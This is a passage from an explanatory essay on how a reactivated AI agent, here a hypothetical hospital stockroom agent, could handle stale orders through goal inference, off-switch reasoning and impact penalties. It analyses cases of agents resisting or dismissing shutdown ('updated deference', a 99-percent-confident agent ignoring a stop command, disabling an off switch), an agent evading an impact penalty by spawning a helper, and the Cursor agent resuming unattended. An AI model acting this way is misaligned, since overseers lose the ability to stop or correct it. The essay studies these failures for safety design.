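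ADK restarts a stopped workflow only when a person or program sends a command with the run's identifier, so the sender can first check whether the job still makes sense. But ADK does not support changing a stopped workflow before resuming it. Someone at the hospital who knew about the new pumps could therefore restart the old plan or abandon it, but could not correct it first.

### An unanswered question in Cursor

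In July 2026, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, started a thread on the company's forum titled *AI agent triggered itself when I was at lunch*. The user had last worked with the agent at 10:55, but the usage log showed a run at 12:28 that used 24.1 million tokens, or 40 percent of the user's premium allowance.

The agent had asked clarifying questions that the user could not answer without an architect. The user left them open, and the computer went to sleep. Cursor's staff recognised the pattern, in which a session left mid-turn can resume when the computer wakes or reconnects to the network, and then keep running unattended. They agreed that an agent with an open question should not resume by itself and called the behaviour a bug, but they had no date for a fix. They advised the user to stop the agent before letting the computer sleep. Cursor refused a refund because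 it had already paid the model's provider.

The staff based their diagnosis on the user's account and its match with a known fault, and nobody in the thread established what the agent had done with the tokens. The gap lasted only about an hour and a half, so the plan had little time to go out of date. The fault was in how the session resumed, because the agent needed an answer and continued without one. Software that restores an agent therefore has to restore both its place in the task and the fact that it was waiting for someone. By default, Cloudflare's software marks an interrupted tool call as failed, even if the call was a question to the user. Developers can override this to keep the question in the conversation word for word.

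### Hiroo Onoda

People can also continue a mission long after its purpose has gone. *Onoda of the Jungle* (Langbart, 2023), an article for the US National Archives, describes how the Japanese army sent Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda to Lubang Island in the Philippines late in the Second World War, with orders not to surrender under any circumstances. He kept resisting until March 1974, preying on the islanders to survive, and stopped when his former commanding officer came to Lubang and formally relieved him of duty. His obituary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2014) gives the same account of his release and says his orders were to stay behind and spy on American troops.

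Onoda had received signs that the war was over. In 1952 aircraft dropped letters and family photographs urging him and his two remaining companions to surrender, but the men decided it was a trick, according to Rare Historical Photos. More than two decades later, the explorer Norio Suzuki persuaded him to stop, on the condition that Suzuki bring Onoda's commanding officer from Japan to release him, according to *Hiroo Onoda* (Irvine, 2023). The officer, Major Taniguchi, had long since left the army and become a bookseller, according to Damn Interesting.

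The case shows how an order can lead its recipient to reject later corrections. Onoda's instructions ruled out surrender and had no end date that he recognised, so appeals to give up looked like something the enemy would send. He would accept release from only one man, who no longer held any military office and could have died at any time in those decades. An agent that accepts corrections only from the manager's old address also depends on one person.

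Anthropic's partial remedy is for its models to be wary of messages that falsely claim authority, but less wary when such a message asks for more caution, because they would follow that request even from an ordinary user. A stockroom agent could likewise accept "don't buy the tubing" on weaker evidence than "go ahead". The rule suits a stockroom because a forged refusal usually does little harm there. It would have suited Onoda less well, because an enemy had good reason to forge an order to stop fighting.

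A dormant agent may be easier to correct than Onoda was, provided that it reads its messages before it acts. Onoda was awake throughout and explained away the evidence that reached him, whereas the agent has received none. The hospital can also sign its messages digitally, so the agent need not rely on recognising one person.

### Galaxy 15

Intelsat's satellite Galaxy 15, which relayed television to North American customers, shows how a system can continue its mission after its operator loses the ability to correct it. On 5 April 2010 it stopped responding to commands but kept its transmitter running, its antennas pointed at the Earth and its solar panels pointed at the Sun. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) reports that Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to move the satellite or turn off its transmitter, then tried and failed to force a shutdown by overloading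 its power system.

At first the continued transmission was useful because it kept customers supplied while Intelsat moved a spare satellite, Galaxy 12, into place. But Galaxy 15 could no longer hold its position, and as it drifted east past other satellites, the same transmission threatened to disrupt their broadcasts. Intelsat had to arrange 15 manoeuvres to limit interference, according to *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie* (SpaceNews, 2011).

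The episode is also relevant to the argument from reliance. The television customers no longer needed Galaxy 15 after moving to Galaxy 12. But Galaxy 15 also carried navigation equipment for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which could not provide the expected service for Alaskan air traffic once the satellite had drifted too far. A reactivated agent may similarly find that some people have replaced its work and others still need it.

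Intelsat expected the satellite to lose its orientation, and therefore its power, that summer. This did not happen until 23 December, when the battery ran down. Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* reports that the satellite then rebooted and Intelsat regained control. Intelsat and the manufacturer blamed an electrostatic discharge that had disrupted the onboard software. They designed patches to keep the satellite responsive after another discharge and to switch off its communications equipment if it did not receive specific ground commands for 21 days.

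A stockroom agent could have a similar rule and stop ordering after three weeks without contact. Its timer would have to use an outside clock, because a timer that stopped with the server would not count the 14 months. In other ways the satellite is a poor model for an agent. It was never dormant, had no plan to reconsider, and could not check whether anyone still wanted its signal. Its owner knew about the problem at once and could warn the neighbours, whereas nobody at the hospital may know that the stockroom agent is running.

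### When continuing is defensible

Continuing is defensible if the mandate is still in force, the agent can recheck the assumptions behind the job, its next steps are reversible, and someone can still correct it. It is easier to tell whether a mandate is still in force if it gives an end date than if it just says "winter". Suppose a manager tells an agent in October to order winter supplies, and the agent restarts in December of the following year. The order would look timely, even though she meant the previous winter. The agent also needs to check its permission when it sends the order, since permission can lapse after start-up.

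The invented figures from the off-switch illustration show the value of rechecking premises. With a loss of 5 for a bad order, sending the old order unchecked was worth 4.0, and asking a principal who is easy to reach was worth 4.4. Suppose the agent first checks the shelves and the wards' equipment, and that this check subtracts nothing from the payoff, catches 80 percent of bad orders and never blocks a good one. Continuing is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 5 = 5.6, which is more than asking. If a bad order loses 20, the same check raises the value of continuing from −2.0 to 4.4, which equals the value of asking.

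The 80 percent figure is optimistic for the stockroom because the agent would not know to check the pumps. If the check catches only 20 percent of bad orders and each one loses 20, continuing is worth −0.4, so the agent should not send the order.

Reversible steps limit the loss from mistakes the check misses, but only if someone notices those mistakes in time. If the supplier allows cancellation within a week, someone has to notice a mistaken order within that week. This requires less from people than reconfirmation does, because nobody has to approve the order in advance. However, someone with authority still has to see what the agent is doing and be able to stop it, which sending messages to the manager's old address does not ensure.

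The tubing order meets none of these conditions. Its mandate is doubtful, the agent can check only some of its premises, the purchase may be hard to reverse, and the agent does not know whether anyone is reading its messages. By contrast, an agent that copies the hospital's stock records to a second server each night should make the next copy without asking, even after 14 months offline, if the conditions are met. In this example, the hospital has authorised the copying for another two years, the agent can confirm that both servers are still in use, each copy is a separate file that staff can delete, and an administrator reads the log every morning.

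## Acting on inferred goals

The manager ordered winter supplies so that the wards would have gloves and tubing they could use. The quantity and type of tubing she specified served that purpose at the time. If the wards have since changed their pumps, an agent that sends the order as worded defeats her purpose. An employee returning from a year's leave would look at the shelves and find out what people had bought and used in the meantime before acting on last year's to-do list.

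The agent can do much the same, because while it was inactive the hospital's staff left traces of what they wanted. Someone chose the boxes now on the shelves and decided where to put them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of shoes lined up at an entrance. Somebody must have made the effort to arrange them, so a household robot can treat them as evidence of what that person likes. Such evidence is available even if nobody answers the agent's messages. It also covers wishes that no one thought to state, such as that a shelving unit should not crush a box left beside the rail.

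An agent that follows an old order to the letter still has to make inferences. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inferring the Unspoken* that instructions are never complete. "Prepare an apple" leaves open whether to wash it, whether to cut it and where to put it, and "restock for the winter" leaves open which winter. An agent that continues its last mission fills these gaps with assumptions from before the dormancy, while one that acts on inferred goals uses current evidence.

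### Simulating the past

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It starts from the observation that a room people have been using is already arranged roughly as they want it. In the paper's example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. If Alice didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now while walking about, so the robot can infer from the intact vase that it should go round.

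RLSP represents Alice's wishes as a reward function, a formula that scores each state of the world. The formula counts features of the state, such as broken vases or apples in a basket, and multiplies each count by a weight. θ is the set of weights, so learning what Alice wants means finding θ.

1. The robot observes one state of the world, s₀, at the moment it starts.
2. It considers every history that could have ended in s₀. A history is a sequence of states and human actions over the previous T steps.
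3. It works out how probable s₀ would be if Alice had acted on a given θ, and adjusts θ to make that probability as high as possible.
4. It adds the result to the reward function that Alice specified, and acts on the sum.

The third step needs a model of how Alice behaves. RLSP assumes that she chooses almost at random between actions of nearly equal value, and almost always takes the best action if it is much better than the rest. The probability of the observed state is then

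p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ),

where the sum runs over all histories τ that end in s₀. For a single history,

p(τ | θ) = p(first state) × ∏ [π(a | s, θ) × P(s′ | s, a)].

For each history, the algorithm starts with the probability of the first state. At every step, it multiplies by the chance that a person with wishes θ would take action a in state s, and by the chance that this action would lead to the next state, s′. The sum of these products over all the histories is the chance that such a person would have left the world as the robot found it.

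Suppose that builders closed the stockroom for the first ten months of the agent's dormancy, so staff have used it for only four. The agent finds two unopened boxes of catheters that were not there before. Suppose also that staff who want catheters in stock order a box in 30 percent of months, and staff who don't want them order one by mistake in 5 percent. Two orders can fall within four months in six ways. If staff want catheters, each way has a probability of about 0.044 (0.3² × 0.7²), for a total of 0.26. If staff don't want them, the total is 0.014. The two boxes are therefore about 20 times as likely if staff want catheters, and an agent that began with even odds would now be 95 percent sure that they do.

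The formula for the fourth step is θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec, where θ_Alice is the inferred part, θ_spec is the specified part, and λ sets how much the specified part counts. For a reactivated agent, θ_spec is the old order. With a very large λ, the agent in effect continues its last mission, and with a λ of zero it acts on inferred goals alone. Shah and colleagues could tune λ in their experiments because they had written the true reward themselves and could measure how much of it the robot obtained. The stockroom agent has no true reward to tune against, and the algorithm does not determine how fast λ should fall as an order ages.

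The inferred part also favours leaving everything alone. Because the algorithm picks θ_Alice to explain s₀, it will usually give s₀ the highest score of any state. Shah and colleagues note that a robot guided only by this score would probably do nothing if it had that option. The choice of λ therefore also determines how readily the agent acts.

### Five tests in small simulated rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, simulated rooms divided into squares. In each one, Alice acted for a while before the robot started. The robot had information about how its world worked, which features might matter and, in the main tests, where Alice had begun. The specified reward usually left out something Alice wanted.

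In the room with the vase, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, so the robot walked around the vase. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, only because Alice's likely routes crossed them.

Another room contained a toy train that moved along a track and would break if the robot stepped on it. RLSP gave broken trains a negative weight but gave the train's position no weight, because the position did not help explain what Alice had done. A different method, which penalised every departure from the initial state, immediately stepped on the train to keep it from moving.

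The apple room tested whether the robot could discover a task without instruction. Two apples lay in a basket that had been empty when Alice began, and there were apple trees nearby. The robot using RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and carried on harvesting. Robots using the rival methods, which only penalise change, harvested nothing.

In the battery room, the toy train stopped after ten steps without a new battery. One of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted to keep it running. The robot delivered the remaining battery even when its instruction mentioned only the purple door. RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because someone who dislikes batteries would behave almost the same way here as someone who likes a running train.

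RLSP failed in the room with the far-away vase. The vase was far from Alice's shortest route to her goal, but it was on the robot's route. Alice would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero and the robot broke the vase. When Shah and colleagues repeated the test without giving the robot Alice's starting position, it avoided the vase. The robot now considered some histories in which Alice's shortest route led through the vase and she had gone around it.

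Fragile items beside the stockroom's rails are like the far-away vases. Staff rarely walk along the rails that the agent's shelving units run on, so an item there would have stayed intact for 14 months whether or not anyone cared about it. If the agent infers no wish about such an item, it should not treat that as permission to move a unit. The second version of the vase test also suggests that the agent does better to stay unsure about where people have been than to assume it knows.

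These tests are an early proof of concept, and Shah and colleagues call the assumptions behind them unrealistic. They wrote the list of features by hand and gave the robot an exact account of how every action changes the room. The stockroom agent has neither the list nor the account, and it has no feature for pump connectors unless someone thought to include one.

### How long people have been acting

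RLSP has to assume a value for T, the number of steps Alice has been acting. Shah and colleagues varied this value to see how much an error matters. The robot did worse when it assumed too short a period, because one or two actions could have served many different goals.

When the agent overestimated how long Alice had been acting, it still correctly inferred what not to disturb, because a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it. But it got worse at inferring tasks to perform. A person who has collected only two apples in 100 steps can't want apples much, because she could have collected many more. The agent also failed in the battery room, because the only history that fit had Alice waiting until the 98th step to supply a battery.

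The catheter example shows the same effect. An agent that reads the length of its dormancy from a clock will assume that staff had 14 months to order catheters, although the builders left them only four. It will therefore count 12 months without an order instead of two. The two boxes ordered are then slightly more likely if staff don't want catheters than if they do, and the agent's confidence that they do falls from 95 to 48 percent.

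Suppose a stack of boxes stands beside a rail. Staff who want it there leave it in place in 99 percent of months, and staff who don't care leave it in place in 90 percent. After four months without a move, an agent that began with even odds is 59 percent sure that staff want the stack left alone. If it wrongly assumes 14 months have passed, it is 79 percent sure. Here the mistake strengthens a correct belief, whereas it weakened the agent's correct belief about what to order.

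This suggests that after a long dormancy, an agent should trust its inferences about what to leave alone more than its inferences about what to do. Extending the finding from gridworlds to hospitals is an untested inference. Shah and colleagues studied one simulated person in a few small rooms, and they warn that real people make long plans, so their result on T may not carry over. Yet an agent that was inactive for 14 months is especially likely to misjudge T, because it knows how long it was away but not for how much of that time people were using the stockroom.

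The stack of boxes would also have stayed where it was if the room had been locked all year, and the agent would then protect it for no reason. That mistake usually does little harm, because the agent only leaves the boxes alone. Underrating a task does more harm, since the agent's next order may omit an item that staff have recently started to buy.

Dormancy adds a difficulty that the gridworlds do not contain. RLSP attributes the state of the world to human choices, but the stockroom agent partly caused the current state of the stockroom. It emptied the bay, so a bay that is still empty is poor evidence that the hospital wants it empty. If the hospital relied on the agent to place orders, some shelves may be bare only because the agent was offline.

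### Later experiments

RLSP lists every possible history, which is feasible only in a tiny world. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with neural networks that start at the observed state and simulate backwards. The paper tests this version, Deep RLSP, on simulated bodies in a physics engine. From a single state of a two-legged "cheetah" balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance in much the same way, though it sometimes fell over. It needed 50 states to learn a jumping gait well. These states included the speed of every joint, so they held more information about movement than a photograph would. Dated purchase records might give the stockroom agent similar information about change over time.

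Simulating the past did not always help. Lindner and colleagues also tried teaching the cheetah to run backwards by rewarding it for staying close to the one observed state. This method scored 12,443, against 5,730 for Deep RLSP and 13,361 for a policy trained on the true reward. It did not reproduce the balancing or the jumping.

Deep RLSP no longer depends on a good estimate of T, because Lindner and colleagues trained the backward simulation on many kinds of movement and use T only to make the learning problem gradually harder. But this robustness comes from discarding information about when and how the history began, so the agent could not use the fact that a stack of boxes has stood undisturbed for 14 months.

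Lindner and colleagues also describe a limit that a better simulation would not remove. If Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it, its state is a poor guide to how clean he wants it. The algorithm also assumes a single person, but in any realistic setting many people shape the same room, each restricted by what the others do. For example, a half-empty shelf in a hospital may reflect a budget cut that every nurse opposed.

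Goal inference works on a larger scale when a person is present. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which house they wanted. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed were wrong and each wrong block counted against it. The *AssistanceZero* assistant instead planned using a network trained to predict the finished house and the person's next action.

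With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about a quarter of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a machine can infer complicated goals, but their assistant could watch everything its partner did. The stockroom agent missed 14 months of activity, and there may be nobody present to correct its first mistake.

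Xu and colleagues tested how well large language models infer household preferences. In each of 5,000 cases, the model received three recordings of a simulated user's earlier behaviour and a vague new instruction, and had to state which preference applied. The preferences concerned how to handle things, where to put them, and what order to do tasks in. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 read exact written logs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from video. Xu and colleagues then withheld the recordings to see how much the models could guess from common sense.

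| Model | Handling and placement, with recordings | Without | Order of tasks, with recordings | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 82% | 78% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 82% | 77% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 32% | 52% | 14% |

The two models with written logs were right about placement in 82 percent of cases without having observed the user. They could predict where most people keep things, but not the order in which this particular user liked to work. In the stockroom, an agent could use common sense to put the gloves on a shelf that staff can reach, but not to work out that the manager's successor prefers small weekly deliveries.

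Xu and colleagues selected the relevant recordings in advance. A deployed agent would have to find them in its own memory, which makes reactivation harder in this respect. After a long dormancy, those memories would also describe how people behaved before the gap. None of these experiments tests whether a language model can infer what people want now from the state of a room it has not seen for a year.

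### When the agent believes it has learned enough

An agent that acts on inferred goals can come to treat instructions as just one more source of evidence. Jeon and colleagues set out the mathematics of this view. They interpret an instruction, the state of a room and a press of the off switch alike, as choices that a roughly rational person makes because of what they want. For the off switch, the person chooses between the robot stopping now and the robot carrying on, and the formula is

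P(off) = exp(β × r_off) / [exp(β × r_off) + exp(β × r_on)],

where r_off and r_on are the rewards of stopping and carrying on, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose the stockroom agent is about to buy the new type of tubing and someone tells it to stop. Let stopping be worth 0 and β be 1. Carrying on is worth 2 if the hospital wants the purchase and −2 if it doesn't. The formula implies that a person who wants the purchase will stop the agent by mistake 12 percent of the time, and a person who doesn't will stop the agent 88 percent of the time. If the agent was 60 percent sure that the hospital wanted the tubing, the command reduces this to 17 percent, and the agent gives up the purchase. If it was 99 percent sure, the command reduces this only to 93 percent. Carrying on still has the higher expected value, so the agent has reason to dismiss the command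 as a mistake.

In Jeon and colleagues' account, a robot stops when someone presses the off switch, and also learns to avoid what it was about to do. But if an agent stops only because of what it can learn from the command about people's wishes, it has less reason to stop as it grows more confident that it already knows them. The robot in the off-switch game likewise had no reason to wait once it was sure what the person wanted.

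*Updated deference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes a flaw in one plan for making an AI accept shutdown. The plan is to leave the AI unsure of its own goal and tell it that people know more about the goal than it does. But the AI has a better option, which is to study people until it knows the goal and then pursue the goal itself. The article calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the AI rates acting on its present guess at 4, letting people switch it off and take over at 6, and studying people before acting at 8. It would rather be switched off than act on a guess, but it would rather study people than be switched off. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is unsure of the goal.

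The article considers making the AI believe that it can't learn the goal from people's behaviour. But the AI has a reason to defer to people only if their behaviour tends to serve the true goal, and in that case it can learn the goal from what they do. If people's behaviour serves every possible goal fairly well, watching them reveals little, but the AI can probably find something that serves all of those goals better. If the AI's uncertainty has no connection with human behaviour, it will average over the possible goals and act as though it were certain. For example, an AI that can't tell whether it should make paperclips or staples would fill half the universe with each.

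None of this would matter if the AI had truly learned what people want, because they would have no need to correct it. *Updated deference* assumes that the AI's conclusions will be wrong, because nobody knows how to set up its initial uncertainty so that evidence reliably leads it to the right goal. A solution would need an AI that expects its reasoning to stay wrong even after it has taken all the evidence into account, including people's belief that it is wrong.

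*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a very simple robot that people can't correct. A person and the robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that the person places blocks as if working alone. A person building A must put the next block at the side, while a person building B could equally well put it at the side or on top, so a block at the side is twice as likely if the person wants A.

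If the robot's initial belief in A is b, it rises to 2b/(1 + b) when the person puts a block at the side. A belief of 20 percent, for example, rises to only 33 percent, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes B. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, the person has no move that leads to A.

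An agent that restores its old beliefs at full strength after dormancy could be confident enough in them to discount a stop command. An agent that starts out unsure is safer at first, but it may have 14 months of purchase records to read. Reading them may make it confident enough to discount the command within its first hour, even though it has learned nothing about the reasons for the purchases.

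Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot should assume the person chooses blocks partly to send it a signal. The robot can then infer that a person who puts a block at the side wants shape A, because someone who wanted B would have put it on top. In their example, this lets a fully rational person obtain either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. The method works in games where each goal has its own signal and sending it has no downside. After reactivation, the agent could interpret messages from staff this way. It would be a mistake to interpret what people did during the previous 14 months as signals too, because nobody arranged the shelves with a dormant agent in mind.

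### Inferred goals as questions and constraints

The agent can also use what it infers without starting work on it, by treating its inferences as limits on what it does and using them to form the questions it sends to the hospital. Shah and colleagues suggest parts of this. They doubt whether a robot should perform inferred tasks at all, since it might do one and neglect what Alice explicitly asked for. They propose dividing θ_Alice into the task Alice was pursuing, such as walking to the black door, and the conditions she respected on the way, such as not breaking vases. The robot would drop the task and combine the conditions with its explicit instruction. They also suggest that it might tell Alice about any conflict between her instruction and her inferred wishes, and ask for more information.

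Shah and colleagues did not build such a system, and separating tasks from conditions may be hard. One method they mention is to assume that several people with different tasks shaped the same room. The agent then treats whatever they all respected as a condition and whatever varied between them as a task. This method suits a hospital stockroom better than a private house, because dozens of people use the stockroom for different purposes.

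Suppose the stockroom agent finds that staff have refilled the bay it once emptied, and that the wards have taken none of the old tubing for eight months. It infers a constraint from the full bay and does not clear it again. It also drafts a question about the tubing: "The wards stopped using this tubing in March. Which pumps do they have now, and should I cancel the unsent order?" Someone in the purchasing office can answer this more easily than a request to resume a 14-month-old job, and the question draws attention to the most important fact, that the wards have stopped using the tubing.

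Putting the inference into words may also make it more accurate. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5's plans for handling and placement were on average 6.1 edits away from the correct plan when it planned directly from the recordings. The distance fell to 2.4 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and to 0.14 when it received the correct preference. Most of the error left after it wrote down the preference therefore came from misjudging what the user wanted, which a person at the hospital could correct in one sentence.

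This use of inferred goals also avoids part of the problem of fully updated deference. A fixed rule against starting any task the agent has only inferred does not weaken as the agent becomes more confident. The rule must be independent of the agent's own estimates, like the start-up check for an agent that halts. An agent that is sure of the answer may still word its question to get a yes, so the message should include the evidence as well as the conclusion.

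Inferred constraints can be wrong. If somebody left a pallet in front of a fire door 13 months ago and nobody moved it, the agent will infer that staff want it there. The agent should leave the pallet there but report it. When an inferred constraint conflicts with something the agent would otherwise have good reason to do, the agent should ask about the conflict, since the constraint may only reflect neglect.

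Correctly inferring what people want does not give an agent permission to act on it. If the hospital has moved large purchases to a central office, the agent has no authority to buy the new tubing, however much the wards need it. The shelves offer evidence of what people want, but hardly any of who may approve a purchase. The agent can draft an order and send the draft to the central office for a decision.

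## Taking only minimal-impact actions

An agent that doesn't know what the hospital wants can still choose the action that leaves the hospital more options. If the stockroom agent only saves the tubing order as a draft, the hospital can still buy the old tubing, buy the new type or buy nothing. Sending the order would spend the hospital's money and soon fill the bay.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) turns this into a general argument. It describes agent design as a repeated exchange in which designers specify a goal, the agent pursues it, and the designers correct the goal when they notice a mistake. A correction only helps if the agent can still achieve the corrected goal. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place can be redirected, but one that has wrecked an expensive machine can no longer use it. Large accidents also tend to obstruct many goals at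 once. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that keeps a wide range of goals achievable will therefore probably keep the right one achievable, even if it doesn't know which one that is.

The argument is stronger after long inactivity, because the old goal is more likely to be wrong and the correction may take weeks to arrive. The agent can do minimal-impact work without a reply, and that work may make a reply more likely. In the off-switch illustration, waiting for a principal who answers half the time was worth 2.0 if the order had a 60 percent chance of being good. If a notice on the stockroom door raises the chance of an answer to 70 percent, waiting is worth 3.2.

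A small impact is hard to define because the agent has to compare the world with some other state of the world, and after 14 months there are several to choose from. If it chooses the wrong one, it may do more damage than it would have with no limit on its impact.

### The penalised reward

An impact penalty is a number that the designers subtract from the agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a formula that covers most proposals:

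R = R_spec − λ · d(state, baseline)

R_spec is the reward the designers specified, here the value of finishing the winter order. The baseline is the state of the world against which the agent measures change, and d is the distance between the actual state and the baseline. λ sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of distance.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* why they prefer penalizing irreversible actions to forbidding them. One of their imagined agents can save a little time by breaking a vase in its path, and another has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban would prevent both actions. A penalty of the right size makes the first agent walk round the vase, because it gains so little by breaking it, but lets the second make the omelette.

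The distance d also needs a definition. One simple measure is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline. But an agent that has broken one vase can never return, so it already pays the maximum penalty and loses nothing more by breaking another 99. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures how many other states have become harder to reach. It starts from a score for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

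reach(x, y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the journey takes, and γ is a number slightly below 1, so longer journeys score lower. E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away scores 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. The distance is the average loss of reachability over all states s, where |S| is the number of states:

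d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

Taking the larger of the difference and zero means that states which have become easier to reach do not count.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, looks at goals where relative reachability looks at states. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are extra goals that the agent uses only for measurement. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing:

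PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

SCALE(s) can be the sum of the values Q_i(s, nothing). Dividing by it makes the result independent of the units of the auxiliary goals. The vertical bars mean that AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses.

In the invented example below, the hospital might want any of four things next, and each has a score for how easily the agent could achieve it.

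| What the hospital might want | If the agent does nothing | If it buys the old tubing |
|---|---|---|
| A bay full of old tubing | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| A bay full of new tubing | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A clear bay | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The tubing budget unspent | 0.9 | 0 |

If these were the only four states, relative reachability would give the purchase a distance of 0.375, the average of 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. AUP also counts the gain of 0.1 in the first row, so its penalty totals 1.6, or 0.44 after division by a scale of 3.6. Saving a draft changes none of the four scores, so it has no penalty under either method.

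Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in simulated rooms of a few squares. This supports their claim that most goals depend on much the same things, but a hospital is far more complicated than those rooms. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute exact relative reachability in anything more complex than such rooms, because it requires a score for every pair of states.

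Both methods measure what the agent can do, which is only a rough guide to what the hospital's staff can do. If the agent parks a shelving unit across an aisle and can move it back within a minute, the penalty is tiny, but a nurse who needs something from that aisle during that minute can't move the unit. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes a related loophole, in which an agent penalized for gaining abilities can start an independent helper program whose abilities do not count as its own.

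### Why AUP counts gains

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more able to achieve goals, as well as less able, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent that is switched off can't achieve any goal, so if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. This matters at reactivation because the technician who restored the old server may be about to shut it down again.

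Turner and colleagues tested this in a room where the agent could reach its goal only by disabling an off switch within two steps. The AUP agent left the switch alone, but a variant penalised only for losses disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference there when they measured change against a world in which the agent had never acted.

Besides counting gains, the agent has to look far enough ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step on which the agent is still running, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and doing nothing now but disabling it on the next step is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. Turner and colleagues instead compare two simulated futures in which the agent takes no further action after the present step. If it disables the switch now, it stays on, and if it does nothing, it is turned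 off, so the penalty is large. A version of AUP without these simulated futures failed the test.

### Three possible baselines

A reactivated agent could measure its impact against the world as it was when its dormancy began, as it would be if nobody had woken the agent, or as it would be if the agent did nothing at the present step. Researchers have studied close equivalents of all three, which they call the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines.

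Krakovna and colleagues test for interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a particular square, and can do so equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. If its baseline is the starting state, the eaten sushi counts as a change to the world, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. In a stockroom, the same fault would mean undoing what staff did while the agent was dormant.

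An agent penalized for changes relative to an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened had it never acted, may undo the results of its own task. This is called offsetting. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken had the agent never acted, so the intact vase counts as a change and the agent keeps being penalized for it. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

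The stepwise baseline avoids both faults in these tests. It compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. The table shows the results for relative reachability with γ at 0.99, on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the fault.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
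| Starting state | 0 | Good |
| Agent never acted | Near 1 | 0 |
| Agent does nothing at this step | Near 1 | Good |

In both rooms, an agent with the wrong baseline did much worse than one with no impact penalty. AUP had the same two faults when Turner and colleagues tested it with these baselines in similar rooms.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later found a case where the stepwise baseline fails. An agent has to leave a house and go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the penalty includes the vase that will break. But once the agent is outside with the door open, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase. The agent gains nothing by closing the door and walks away. In a baseline that runs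 from the beginning, the vase is still intact, so the agent closes the door. The 2020 paper therefore recommends running the baseline from the beginning, although the 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise version.

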